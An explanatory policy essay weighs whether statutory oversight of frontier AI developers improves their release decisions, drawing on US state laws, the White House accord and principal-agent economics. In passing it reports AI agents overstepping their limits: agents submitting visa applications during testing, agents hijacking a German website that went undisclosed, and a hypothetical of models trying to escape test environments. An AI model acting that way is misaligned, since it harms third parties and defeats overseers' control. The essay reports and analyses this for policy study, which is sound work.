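# Does Statutory Oversight of AI Developers Improve or Degrade Their Decisions?

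## What oversight is and how to judge a decision

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they decide mostly for themselves what to train, how to test it and when to put it on the market. Lawmakers call them frontier developers, though the legal definition varies. California's starts at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the European thresholds are lower. In the past few years governments have tried to influence these companies' decisions by asking for promises or passing laws. Statutory oversight means review of a body's conduct by a legislature, agency, court or licensed auditor acting under a law. It excludes voluntary promises, including those made at the White House.

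Engineers at a hypothetical company have finished a new model, and its testers have checked whether the model could help someone break into a business's computer network. In 200 attempts against a simulated network, the model got in 6 times. The company has published a safety framework that sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. In it, the company promises extra safeguards for any model that can help with such break-ins "reliably". A 3% success rate doesn't look reliable, but the testers had only nine days, and one of them thinks better tools would have raised the rate considerably. A rival is about to launch, and the chief executive must decide whether to release the model now, hold it for a month of further work, or sell it to a few trusted customers.

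Somebody at the company will make that choice. Who else should be able to question it, and should they get to do so before the release or only afterwards?

### Principals and agents

Economists call someone who wants something done a principal, and the person who does it and knows more about it an agent. When a car owner takes squealing brakes to a garage, she is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. The mechanic can see the brake pads and the owner can't, and this information asymmetry lets him sell a repair that the car doesn't need or skip one that it does. The owner can ask for an itemized bill, pay a second garage to check the work, or insist on approving any work before it starts. Each of these reduces the mechanic's autonomy, his freedom to decide without another's approval. Each also has a drawback, even if it is only a delay of several days while an owner who knows nothing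 about brakes decides what to do.

The comparison with brakes fits AI less well in one respect. Mechanics understand brakes, but an AI developer may not know whether its model is dangerous, even though it knows far more about the model than any official does. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at a research institute that favors compulsory audits, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." An overseer who learns everything the company knows may still have only a figure like 6 out of 200 and disagreement about what it means.

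### Forms of oversight, from light to heavy

The lightest form of oversight is reporting, where a company must tell an authority about certain events, usually accidents, within a set time. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Public disclosure lets more people, including journalists, researchers and competitors, compare what a company wrote with what it did.

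In a hearing, legislators question executives, who don't choose the subject. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the party's oversight topics.

In an audit, an outsider checks a company's conduct against a standard. Illinois SB 315 will require one every year, while California only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would go further for the very largest developers. They would have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to assess a developer's safeguards, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

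Inspection puts government officials on the premises, sometimes with the power to stop the work. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposal for federal AI charters, which Broadband Breakfast also describes, includes inspectors who could order emergency shutdowns.

Prior approval means that a decision cannot take effect until someone consents to it, whereas an after-the-fact audit examines a decision already in effect. Jayapal's proposal leans toward prior approval, since high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release. No comparable requirement binds frontier developers in the United States today. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements, which five companies have entered by CSIS's count.

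This ranking is rough, because a reporting duty backed by large fines could influence a company more than an audit whose results nobody outside the company reads. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would fine companies up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting duties.

### Judging the decision apart from the outcome

Suppose that a well-informed person with all the hypothetical company's information would estimate a 10 percent chance of serious damage if the company released its model. The company releases it, and no damage occurs. Was the release a good decision?

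Some rough numbers help. Say that a month's delay costs $100 million in lost sales, that serious damage would cost $2 billion, and that a month of extra work would remove the danger entirely. Write *p* for the chance of damage, *H* for its size and *D* for the cost of delay. Holding the model is the better choice whenever

*p* × *H* > *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D*/*H*.

Here *D*/*H* is 5 percent. The actual risk is 10 percent, so the company should have waited. It made a bad decision but nothing went wrong, as would happen nine times out of ten. A company that made the same mistake ten times, with independent risks, would still have about a 35 percent chance of nothing going wrong. Releasing at a risk of 1 percent is right on these numbers, but one such release in a hundred will still go wrong.

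So neither a run of releases without incident nor a single disaster is strong evidence about a company's judgment. It is fairer to look at what went into the decision, beginning with whether the company gathered the evidence within reach and whether the people who decided used it. For the invented company, this means asking whether anyone paid for another week with better tools and whether the doubtful tester's opinion reached the chief executive.

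It also matters who would pay for a mistake. If three quarters of the damage would fall on strangers whose networks get broken into, the company's own loss is only $500 million. Its private threshold then rises to 20 percent, so releasing at 10 percent becomes profitable, even if everyone at the company is careful and honest. A good decision counts the harm to outsiders in full. Such harm does occur, though some of it is small. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026.

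Overseers can have the opposite bias. An official whom the public would blame for a disaster but hardly for a delay might feel only a tenth of the delay's cost. Her threshold would then be 0.5 percent, so she would hold back a model with a 1 percent risk, at a cost of $100 million, to avoid an expected $20 million of damage.

These two biases produce the two errors worth counting. A false clearance allows a release that should have been stopped, and a false block stops one that should have gone ahead, judged by the evidence obtainable at the time and not by what happened later. Any reviewer can reduce false clearances by blocking more releases, so a fall in that rate means little unless we also know how the false-block rate changed, whereas better evidence can lower both rates at once.

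Both errors are hard to observe. When a developer withholds a model, no one finds out whether releasing it would have been harmless, and most mistaken releases cause no incident. Because there have been so few frontier releases, much of the evidence has to come from research on older institutions.

### Accountability without performance, and the White House accord

A company is accountable if someone can demand reasons for its decisions and impose consequences if the reasons are poor. Accountability is separate from performance, which is how well the company decides, and a company can have either without the other. Researchers distinguish process accountability, in which decision-makers must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which others judge the decision by how it turned out. Some people also want accountability for its own sake, because they think those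 who bear a risk deserve an explanation. That argument would hold even if oversight did not improve decisions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a useful case for applying the distinction. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI. President Trump announced the accord on September 29, 2026, and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

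The one-page AI Responsibility Accord has four layers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). First, companies are to run internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, both in training and in use, and that keep models from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any that don't. Third, an independent external auditor also checks the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

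The agreement calls for a good deal of checking, but the reports go to the company's own board. It also has no legal force; Trump called it "morally binding". The original text had no firm deadlines and no clear consequences for a company that ignored it (The News International, *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026).

The White House listed deadlines on December 3, when officials met the six companies again, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards. The wording is softer for the board committee, which companies "will aim to have" meet by the same date.

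The accord does not yet impose consequences, though it says its measures might become law "over time". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on October 4 to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton said in October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that his task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. Its recommendations are due about the beginning of February 2027. For now, the accord lets auditors and directors demand reasons but gives nobody outside the companies the power to impose a penalty. It is too early to judge the accord's effect on performance because the first deadline has not passed.

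### Why findings from agencies may not fit companies

Much of the best evidence on oversight concerns public bodies, but AI developers are private firms. A legislature gives a central bank its goal and its power to set interest rates, and can change both. The bank can also delay a decision by a month without losing customers to a rival, as a developer might. A developer's managers are agents of its owners, and the public becomes the developer's principal only to the extent that the law makes it one.

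This matters most when someone argues that developers should be left alone because independent agencies have succeeded. When a legislature leaves a central bank alone, the bank's experts pursue a public goal, whereas a developer's experts serve owners who want a return. Those two goals can diverge in the very cases where outsiders are harmed. Controls that work on an agency also may not work on a firm that has trade secrets and lawyers and can launch elsewhere first.

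Competition also limits what a cautious company can achieve, because the company loses sales by waiting and a competitor may release a product with the same danger anyway. Companies could agree to wait together, but Crowell & Moring warn that even the accord's promise of regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Agencies seldom face this problem. Factories and mines do have owners and competitors, so evidence from inspected industries fits AI companies better in that respect, although inspectors in those industries usually know much better what a dangerous site looks like.

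The overseer isn't neutral either. The task force that Clayton likened to a policeman must also ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Officials with both duties have their own reasons to clear a release.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier developers' safety decisions, and AP found in early December that Congress had no clear consensus on what one should contain. State laws fill part of the gap. The administration has tried to override them through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

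Two entries in the table are about to change. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). On November 19, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, so unless there is a last-minute vote, her new version will have to be introduced in the next Congress.

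| Measure | Status | Main content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Broadband Breakfast |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety disclosures, incident reports, a state oversight office | Broadband Breakfast; Mondaq for the date |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Annual independent audit of compliance | Broadband Breakfast |
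| EU AI Act | In force, with duties phased in since February 2025 | Covers more models and more kinds of risk than any US state law | CSIS |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House; under revision | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, licensed verification, emergency orders | Rep. Trahan's office |
| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadline December 31, 2026 | Internal controls, internal team, external auditor, board committee | Crowell & Moring; Reuters for the date |

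## The case that oversight improves developers' decisions

Joseph Miller is an AI safety researcher who founded PauseAI UK, which wants AI development to slow down. He doubts that developers will protect the public well enough on their own. "They probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in," he said in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

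Senator Elizabeth Warren compared frontier AI to pollution in November, writing that we don't let corporations dump chemicals in the water and hope nobody gets hurt (Warren, 2026). A month later, according to AP, she cited Nvidia's chief executive as an example of how tech billionaires can't police themselves. That dispute was about advanced chips reaching China, so it provides little evidence about how developers decide on releases.

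The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants outside auditors to check developers' work. Miles Brundage founded it after seven years at OpenAI, and The Decoder reports that it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for audits that draw on companies' confidential records.

OpenAI called for binding national rules in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". He asked Congress for common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting, but only for the few companies at the frontier.

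Miller and Lehane want very different futures for AI, but neither has to assume that developers are reckless. A careful company can still decide badly if other people suffer the consequences of its mistakes, if waiting would let a rival take the market, or if the people deciding don't have the facts.

### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million loss from 10 percent to 4 percent. The expected loss falls by $6 million, from $10 million to $4 million. That is more than the precaution costs, so society should buy it.

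The developer compares the same $3 million with its own saving. If it bears a share *s* of any loss, that saving is 6*s*, and it buys the precaution only if

6*s* > 3, which is the same as *s* > 1/2.

A developer that bears 30 percent of the loss would save itself only $1.8 million, so it wouldn't buy the precaution. It would still buy an equally effective one for $1 million. The argument therefore implies that developers would take some precautions but skip those that cost between $1.8 million and $6 million, even though these would prevent more in losses than they cost.

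A law can require the precaution outright or make skipping it expensive. This developer gains $1.2 million by skipping it, so the expected penalty must be larger than that. If auditors catch half of all omissions, the fine must exceed $2.4 million.

Either way, someone has to know how well the precaution works. If it only cut the risk from 10 percent to 8 percent, it would save $2 million in expected harm, and a rule requiring it would waste $1 million. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for frontier AI, so we can work out which way a developer's incentives lean but can only guess how much safety is missing.

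### Why a developer may not wait alone

Suppose two rival companies, A and B, each have a model ready and could spend another month testing it. The market is worth $20 million. If they launch together, they split it evenly. If one launches first, it gets $15 million and the other gets $5 million. Taking the extra month costs a company $1 million. Skipping the tests costs it $3 million in expected accident losses, counting only the losses it would bear itself. The table shows each company's profit in millions of dollars.

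| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 9, B 9 | A 4, B 12 |
| A launches now | A 12, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to launch now or wait. If B waits, A earns 12 by launching and 9 by waiting. If B launches, A earns 7 by launching and 4 by waiting. A therefore earns more by launching whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both launch and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 9 if both had waited. A law that makes both wait gives each company a result that it prefers but can't reach by itself.

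This depends on the size of the accident losses, which were 3 in the example. If they are between 1 and 6, both companies launch early without the rule but would welcome it. If they are above 6, both wait without any law. If they are below 1, neither company wants the rule, though the strangers who bear the rest of the damage might. The law must also cover every serious competitor. If A must wait while B, a foreign company, launches, A earns 4 instead of 7, and the public still faces the risk from B's model. Lehane wants compatible international standards as well as national ones.

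Brundage and colleagues apply similar reasoning to audits. If only some developers accept them, the responsible ones take on the burden while the public stays exposed to risks from the least responsible. They also describe how commercial deadlines push safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model too soon. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and said that the two companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. That is one former employee's judgment, but it is what we would expect from the table.

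Companies rarely ask for rules that cost them money, so OpenAI's support for regulation is some evidence for oversight, but it is weaker because OpenAI may both sincerely want the rules and expect to profit from them. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House argue the big developers are lobbying for rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane answers that start-ups and small developers would be exempt. The exemption helps a company far from the frontier, but a challenger that had nearly caught up would still face the full cost with less revenue to pay for it.

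OpenAI's support has also had limits. In June it proposed compulsory federal tests before release but argued that regulators should not decide whether a model could be released, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Such tests would delay both companies in the table until testing finished, but a company with a bad result could still release its model. In September, Lehane went further and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but he didn't say which official could order a company to stop.

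### Getting the facts to people who can use them

Even a developer that had no rivals and paid for all the harm it caused could make a bad decision because its managers lacked information that someone else had. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to share such information. Developers would send their safety test results and incident records, including near misses, to government, independent experts and one another. Commercially sensitive details of how they train their models would go only to government. Developers would receive one another's reports only if they contributed their own.

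Suppose three developers each catch one model trying to escape its test environment. Each developer could reasonably call its incident a fluke, but an agency that receives all three reports has a pattern to investigate. It can warn the developers, who can then check their own safeguards for the same weakness. Kolt and colleagues also expect that developers who must report test results will be less willing to compromise safety to move faster.

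Reporting duties can also move information within a company. Someone has to decide whether an event must be reported, write it up and get a senior person to sign the report. At the invented company from earlier, where one tester doubted the 3 percent result, a duty to report disputed tests would have put that doubt in writing before an executive. Brundage and colleagues see a similar benefit in audits, because members of a close team often keep their doubts to themselves. The auditors they propose would interview staff and give the full findings to the board.

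So far, lawmakers have learned a good deal from the press. In November, leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after Axios reported on safety alarms inside frontier companies (Mills 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, in The Business Times, reports that OpenAI officials knew for weeks, but did not disclose, that the company's agents had hijacked a German website. Lehane's statement, published the same day as that report, proposes requiring a company to promptly notify an organization in writing if the company's models break through its security during development or testing and get into protected systems or confidential information.

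There is some direct evidence that outside scrutiny helps. Brundage and colleagues point to pre-release tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. But the developers had volunteered for these tests, so the results leave open whether a law would add anything, except at a company that would otherwise refuse testing.

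A report is also useless to an agency that can't interpret it. Kolt and colleagues say the officials receiving reports would need technical skill, secure storage, legal authority and independence, and that governments would have to build much of this capacity. Auditors also have limits. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

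### An economic model of safety spending

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models mathematically how much profit-seeking firms would spend on safety and how rules would change that amount. In the model, one provider sells access to an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot.

The provider first chooses how much safety training to pay for. Each agency then bargains with it over the access fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and chooses how much to sell. When the chatbot has an accident, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency pays. More training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

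The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay more for a safer system. But it has to bargain over the price and gets only part of what its investment is worth to them. It may therefore invest less than would maximize the industry's profits, even without counting harm to the public.

If the provider trains on *n* units of safety data and an agency adds *k* units, the agency's safety level is

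*k* + *n*^ρ,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits each agency's work less well than the agency's own. Some invented numbers show what follows. Let ρ be 1/2, so that *n*^ρ is the square root of *n*. There are 16 agencies, each of which finds it profitable to reach a safety level of 10, and data costs everyone the same.

A provider that captures half the gains will choose 16 units. These are worth 4 to each agency, which adds 6 of its own, so the industry buys 16 + 96 = 112 units. The total is lowest when the provider supplies 64 units. These are worth 8 to each agency, which adds only 2, so the industry buys 64 + 32 = 96.

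A rule that requires 64 units from the provider therefore saves money but makes nobody safer, since the agencies cut back by as much as they gain. The rule raises safety only if it requires more than 100 units. At 144, every agency has a safety level of 12 and adds nothing. Regulators could instead set a minimum safety level for the agencies' finished chatbots, which would raise safety only if it were above 10.

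In Tsoy's model, neither kind of rule lowers an agency's safety level as long as everyone stays in the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one customer, weak rules backfired. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining.

Strict rules can still do damage because they reduce profits. If a rule requires a provider to spend more than it can recover in fees, the provider leaves the market. Agencies may also give up on AI if the standard for their own chatbots is too high. The model doesn't estimate either threshold in dollars, so a legislator can't use it to judge whether a particular bill is too strict.

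Tsoy's results on competition give advocates of oversight less support. Rivalry generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because accidents raise an agency's costs and a safer agency can undercut the others. But these agencies pay for their own accidents. Developers racing to release something that mostly endangers strangers have a different problem, and Tsoy doesn't model a race to launch first, even when sketching a case with several providers. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. It supports minimum standards for everyday failures, but is much weaker evidence about the disasters that worry Miller.

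### Liability, insurance and reputation

Someone who accepts the arithmetic might still prefer lawsuits to oversight. If victims could always sue and recover all their losses, *s* would rise to 1 and the developer would buy the $3 million precaution without an inspector.

A company can't pay out more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses "judgment-proof" firms, whose possible liabilities exceed their assets. A developer with $40 million can pay at most 40 percent of a $100 million loss, so the precaution saves it $2.4 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Today's leading developers have far more money than this, but the same problem appears whenever the possible damage exceeds the company's worth. An expected government bailout also limits what the company stands to lose.

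Moving liability from an AI system's users to its developer may not help either. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that splitting existing liability between the two leaves safety investment unchanged, because the developer passes its share on through higher fees. Adding new liability raises investment if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the new liability mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall.

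Insurance looks more promising. If an insurer covered the whole $100 million and set the premium equal to the expected loss, a developer would pay $10 million without the precaution and $4 million with it. The developer would then spend $3 million on the precaution to save $6 million in premiums. But the insurer has to be able to check that the precaution is in place. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the insured developer has even less reason to take the precaution.

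The developer also has to want the insurance. If it has $40 million in assets and takes no precaution, it expects to lose $4 million uninsured, so a $10 million premium, most of which would protect other people, is a bad deal.

Trout thinks insurers could make frontier AI safer but probably won't without a carefully designed legal mandate. The mandate would cover catastrophic risks, encourage a specialized insurer or a mutual (an insurer that its policyholders own), and prevent developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research. Trout acknowledges that while some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. If Trout is right, a law is still necessary, but insurers would do much of the checking that government inspectors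 might otherwise have done.

The remaining incentive is reputation. The Decoder notes that business customers and insurers could push developers into accepting audits without a government mandate, and Brundage and colleagues want government buyers to require audits too. This pressure should work best when the victims are the developer's own customers, because other victims, such as strangers whose networks are broken into, can't take their business elsewhere. Trout concludes that markets already discipline firms fairly well for small risks and for accidents that hurt their own customers.

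Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, to hurt the whole industry's reputation. The developer responsible would bear only part of that damage, so even a company that cared a great deal about its reputation would spend too little to prevent such an accident.

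## The case that oversight makes their decisions worse

A developer may spend too little on safety and still make better decisions than an official who overrules it. Dean Ball worked in the White House for five months and, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours, was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that the government's supposedly voluntary testing program had become compulsory licensing. He added that nobody could find out what a company had to do to get a license, because the officials didn't know either.

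Ball thinks the dangers are real and wants government-licensed private auditors to check the largest developers. He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, though he presented the proposal as his own.

A 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a program under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before they release it to other trusted partners. In the order, President Trump said that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was not convinced that the program is voluntary, and Tech Policy Press quotes him on the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'".

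The administration briefly considered licensing, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, suggested an approval process for new models like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the White House chief of staff then had to reassure the industry (Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*). In July the outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*). The administration's proposals to Congress also oppose any new federal AI regulator and rely on existing agencies, according to Digital Health Insights.

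Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects a vetting agency to lead to capture, politicization and legal uncertainty. But in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) argues that informal pressure is worse than a formal licensing process, which at least requires public reasons and allows appeals. He wants Congress to pass a statute with clear limits. Both Ball and Londoño would therefore accept some statutory oversight, and they mainly object to prior approval by government officials.

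### An overseer who knows too little

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a model of how an overseer can leave everyone worse informed. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If an official must approve every release but can't evaluate any of them, and always accepts the company's recommendations, she has formal authority but the company has real authority.

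In the model, an agent and a principal choose among projects that look alike at first. Some would be disastrous, so neither will pick one without knowing more. The agent can put effort into research, which reveals everything about the projects with probability *e* and nothing otherwise. The principal does her own research and learns everything with probability *E*. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent wants. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favorite and she approves it.

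The agent's research therefore gets him his way only when the principal knows nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. If his favorite project is worth *b* to him, he keeps adding effort until

marginal cost of effort = (1 − *E*) × *b*.

The more likely the overseer is to overrule the developer, the less effort the developer puts into becoming informed. Suppose the overseer is informed with probability *E* and the developer with probability *e*, and the developer's marginal cost of effort is 1.25 × *b* × *e*, where *b* is the developer's gain from getting its preferred decision. The developer then chooses *e* = 0.8(1 − *E*), and the chance that at least one of them is informed is *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*.

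| Chance that the overseer is informed | Chance that the developer is informed | Chance that someone is informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no overseer) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

An overseer who is informed half the time is worse than none on this measure, because the developer cuts its research by more than she makes up for. She improves on having no overseer only if she is informed more than three quarters of the time. At the invented company, managers might decline to pay for another week of testing if they expected an agency to run its own tests and base its decision on the results.

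The US government seems nearer the middle of the table than the bottom. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that CAISI has a budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI and law program at the University of Texas, notes in the same article that less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government. Ball wrote in June that senior officials had fired a new CAISI director within days of hiring him, and that the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the preceding crisis.

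The table leaves out what the informed party does with the information, and that changes the answer. Aghion and Tirole write α for congruence, the share of her best possible payoff that the principal gets, on average, when the agent has his way. Leaving aside the cost of her own research, her expected share is

*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α.

The public gets 0.8α with no overseer and 0.5 + 0.2α with a half-informed one, where α is the share of the best choice's public benefit that the developer's favorite choice provides. The half-informed overseer is worse than none only if α is above about 0.83. If α is 0.95, she lowers the public's benefit from 0.76 to 0.69. If α is 0.6, she raises it from 0.48 to 0.62, even though she and the developer together know less than the developer would without her. Nobody has measured α for frontier AI, but a developer that bears a small part of the harm it causes and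 fears losing the market to a rival probably isn't at 0.95 on the releases that matter most.

An ignorant principal can also demand proof. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the plausible projects would hurt the principal, and the agent can show her evidence that she can verify. She can then withhold approval until he rules that project out. A regulator that does this gives the developer a reason to do more research, because the developer can't get approval without evidence. But the evidence has to be verifiable, and a 3 percent success rate that the company's own testers dispute doesn't prove much.

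Aghion and Tirole's model also doesn't apply to conduct that everyone already knows is wrong. They say that more checking makes the agent behave better when the offense is tax cheating or embezzlement. Failing to report a break-in within 72 hours is that kind of offense, but misjudging an unfamiliar AI model is much closer to the search among unknown projects that they describe.

Another of their results is that when the two parties' interests are far apart, an agent who can be overruled does better by withholding information that would help the principal investigate. An agent she can't overrule always gains when she is better informed. The companies that now let CAISI test their models might therefore become less helpful if it gained the power to block a release. The model assumes that no contract can compel the agent to share what he knows. A law can compel disclosure and punish concealment,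 but it's hard to make an engineer mention an odd result that no form covers.

All of this is theory. Economists have also run field experiments on whether close control makes real officials work less well.

### Safety work that nobody can measure

An overseer can do damage even if she never blocks a release. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure.

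Their other example is home remodeling. Delays are common and miserable for the homeowner, yet contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because the homeowner also wants care and helpful advice, which she can't measure. If builders are willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee, she can ask them to divide it sensibly among speed, care and advice. Once she pays for speed, they focus only on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, under these assumptions, the best contract has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Commercial construction contracts often reward punctuality, and they suggest this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

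For AI, the measurable task might be completing the documents that a law requires, and the unmeasurable one might be looking for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best reward when the overseer measures one task perfectly and the other not at all. It comes to

reward = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and *d* is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each extra measured one. Suppose that an hour of paperwork produces $100 of safety and an hour of open-ended searching produces $300. If each extra hour of paperwork displaces a quarter of an hour of searching, the best reward is 100 − 75 = $25 an hour, far less than the paperwork seems to be worth. If it displaces half an hour, the answer is −$50, and the regulator should be discouraging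 paperwork.

The sign of *d* isn't fixed, however. Someone who has to write down how she tested a model may notice an attack she forgot to try. If every hour of paperwork led to a quarter of an hour more searching, the best reward would be $175. The paper makes the same point about teaching: rewards for basic skills become more attractive if teaching them makes higher-order skills easier to teach.

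Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for one kind of work don't draw anyone away from the other. A developer could therefore hire compliance staff to fill in the required forms while its researchers continue their research. That would help less if only the researchers knew enough to fill in the forms.

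A more basic objection is that frontier developers, unlike a builder on a fixed fee, already earn large rewards from the market for launching early and selling a lot, both of which are easy to measure. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's logic, those rewards draw attention away from unmeasured safety work even without a regulator. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task indirectly by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. A rule that made both companies in the earlier launch game wait a month would work in this way, reducing the gain from rushing without requiring anyone to score the safety work.

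Better measurement would also help. Brundage and colleagues find that even the best current outside assessments don't draw extensively on confidential information, whereas audits in older industries do. They want auditors to examine the whole organization as well as individual systems. But Ball concedes that the private auditors he favors would at first mostly check whether a company was following its own safety framework. A company could pass that check by keeping excellent records, even if its framework required little.

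### Blame for harm, but not for delay

Over her career, a regulator can learn the bias toward false blocks described earlier. Legislators will summon her to explain if she clears a product that hurts people, but they may never hear about a product she holds back that would have helped people.

The classic case is drug approval. Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 patients a year and kill 50 through a side effect. Each year of delay would cause a net 950 deaths. The 50 killed by the drug would have death certificates that named it, and their families could testify. The 1,000 who died waiting would appear to have died of heart disease, and none of their families could be sure that the drug would have saved them. Critics of the FDA argue that this difference leads it to demand too much evidence and take too long.

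The FDA's defenders can point to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. The agency held back approval in the early 1960s and spared most American families. One success doesn't show that the FDA is cautious to the right degree, but it does show why we can't call a long delay an error unless we know what the drug would have done. Londoño considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed and a poor model for AI, but still credits the FDA with deciding on technical grounds tied to specific risks.

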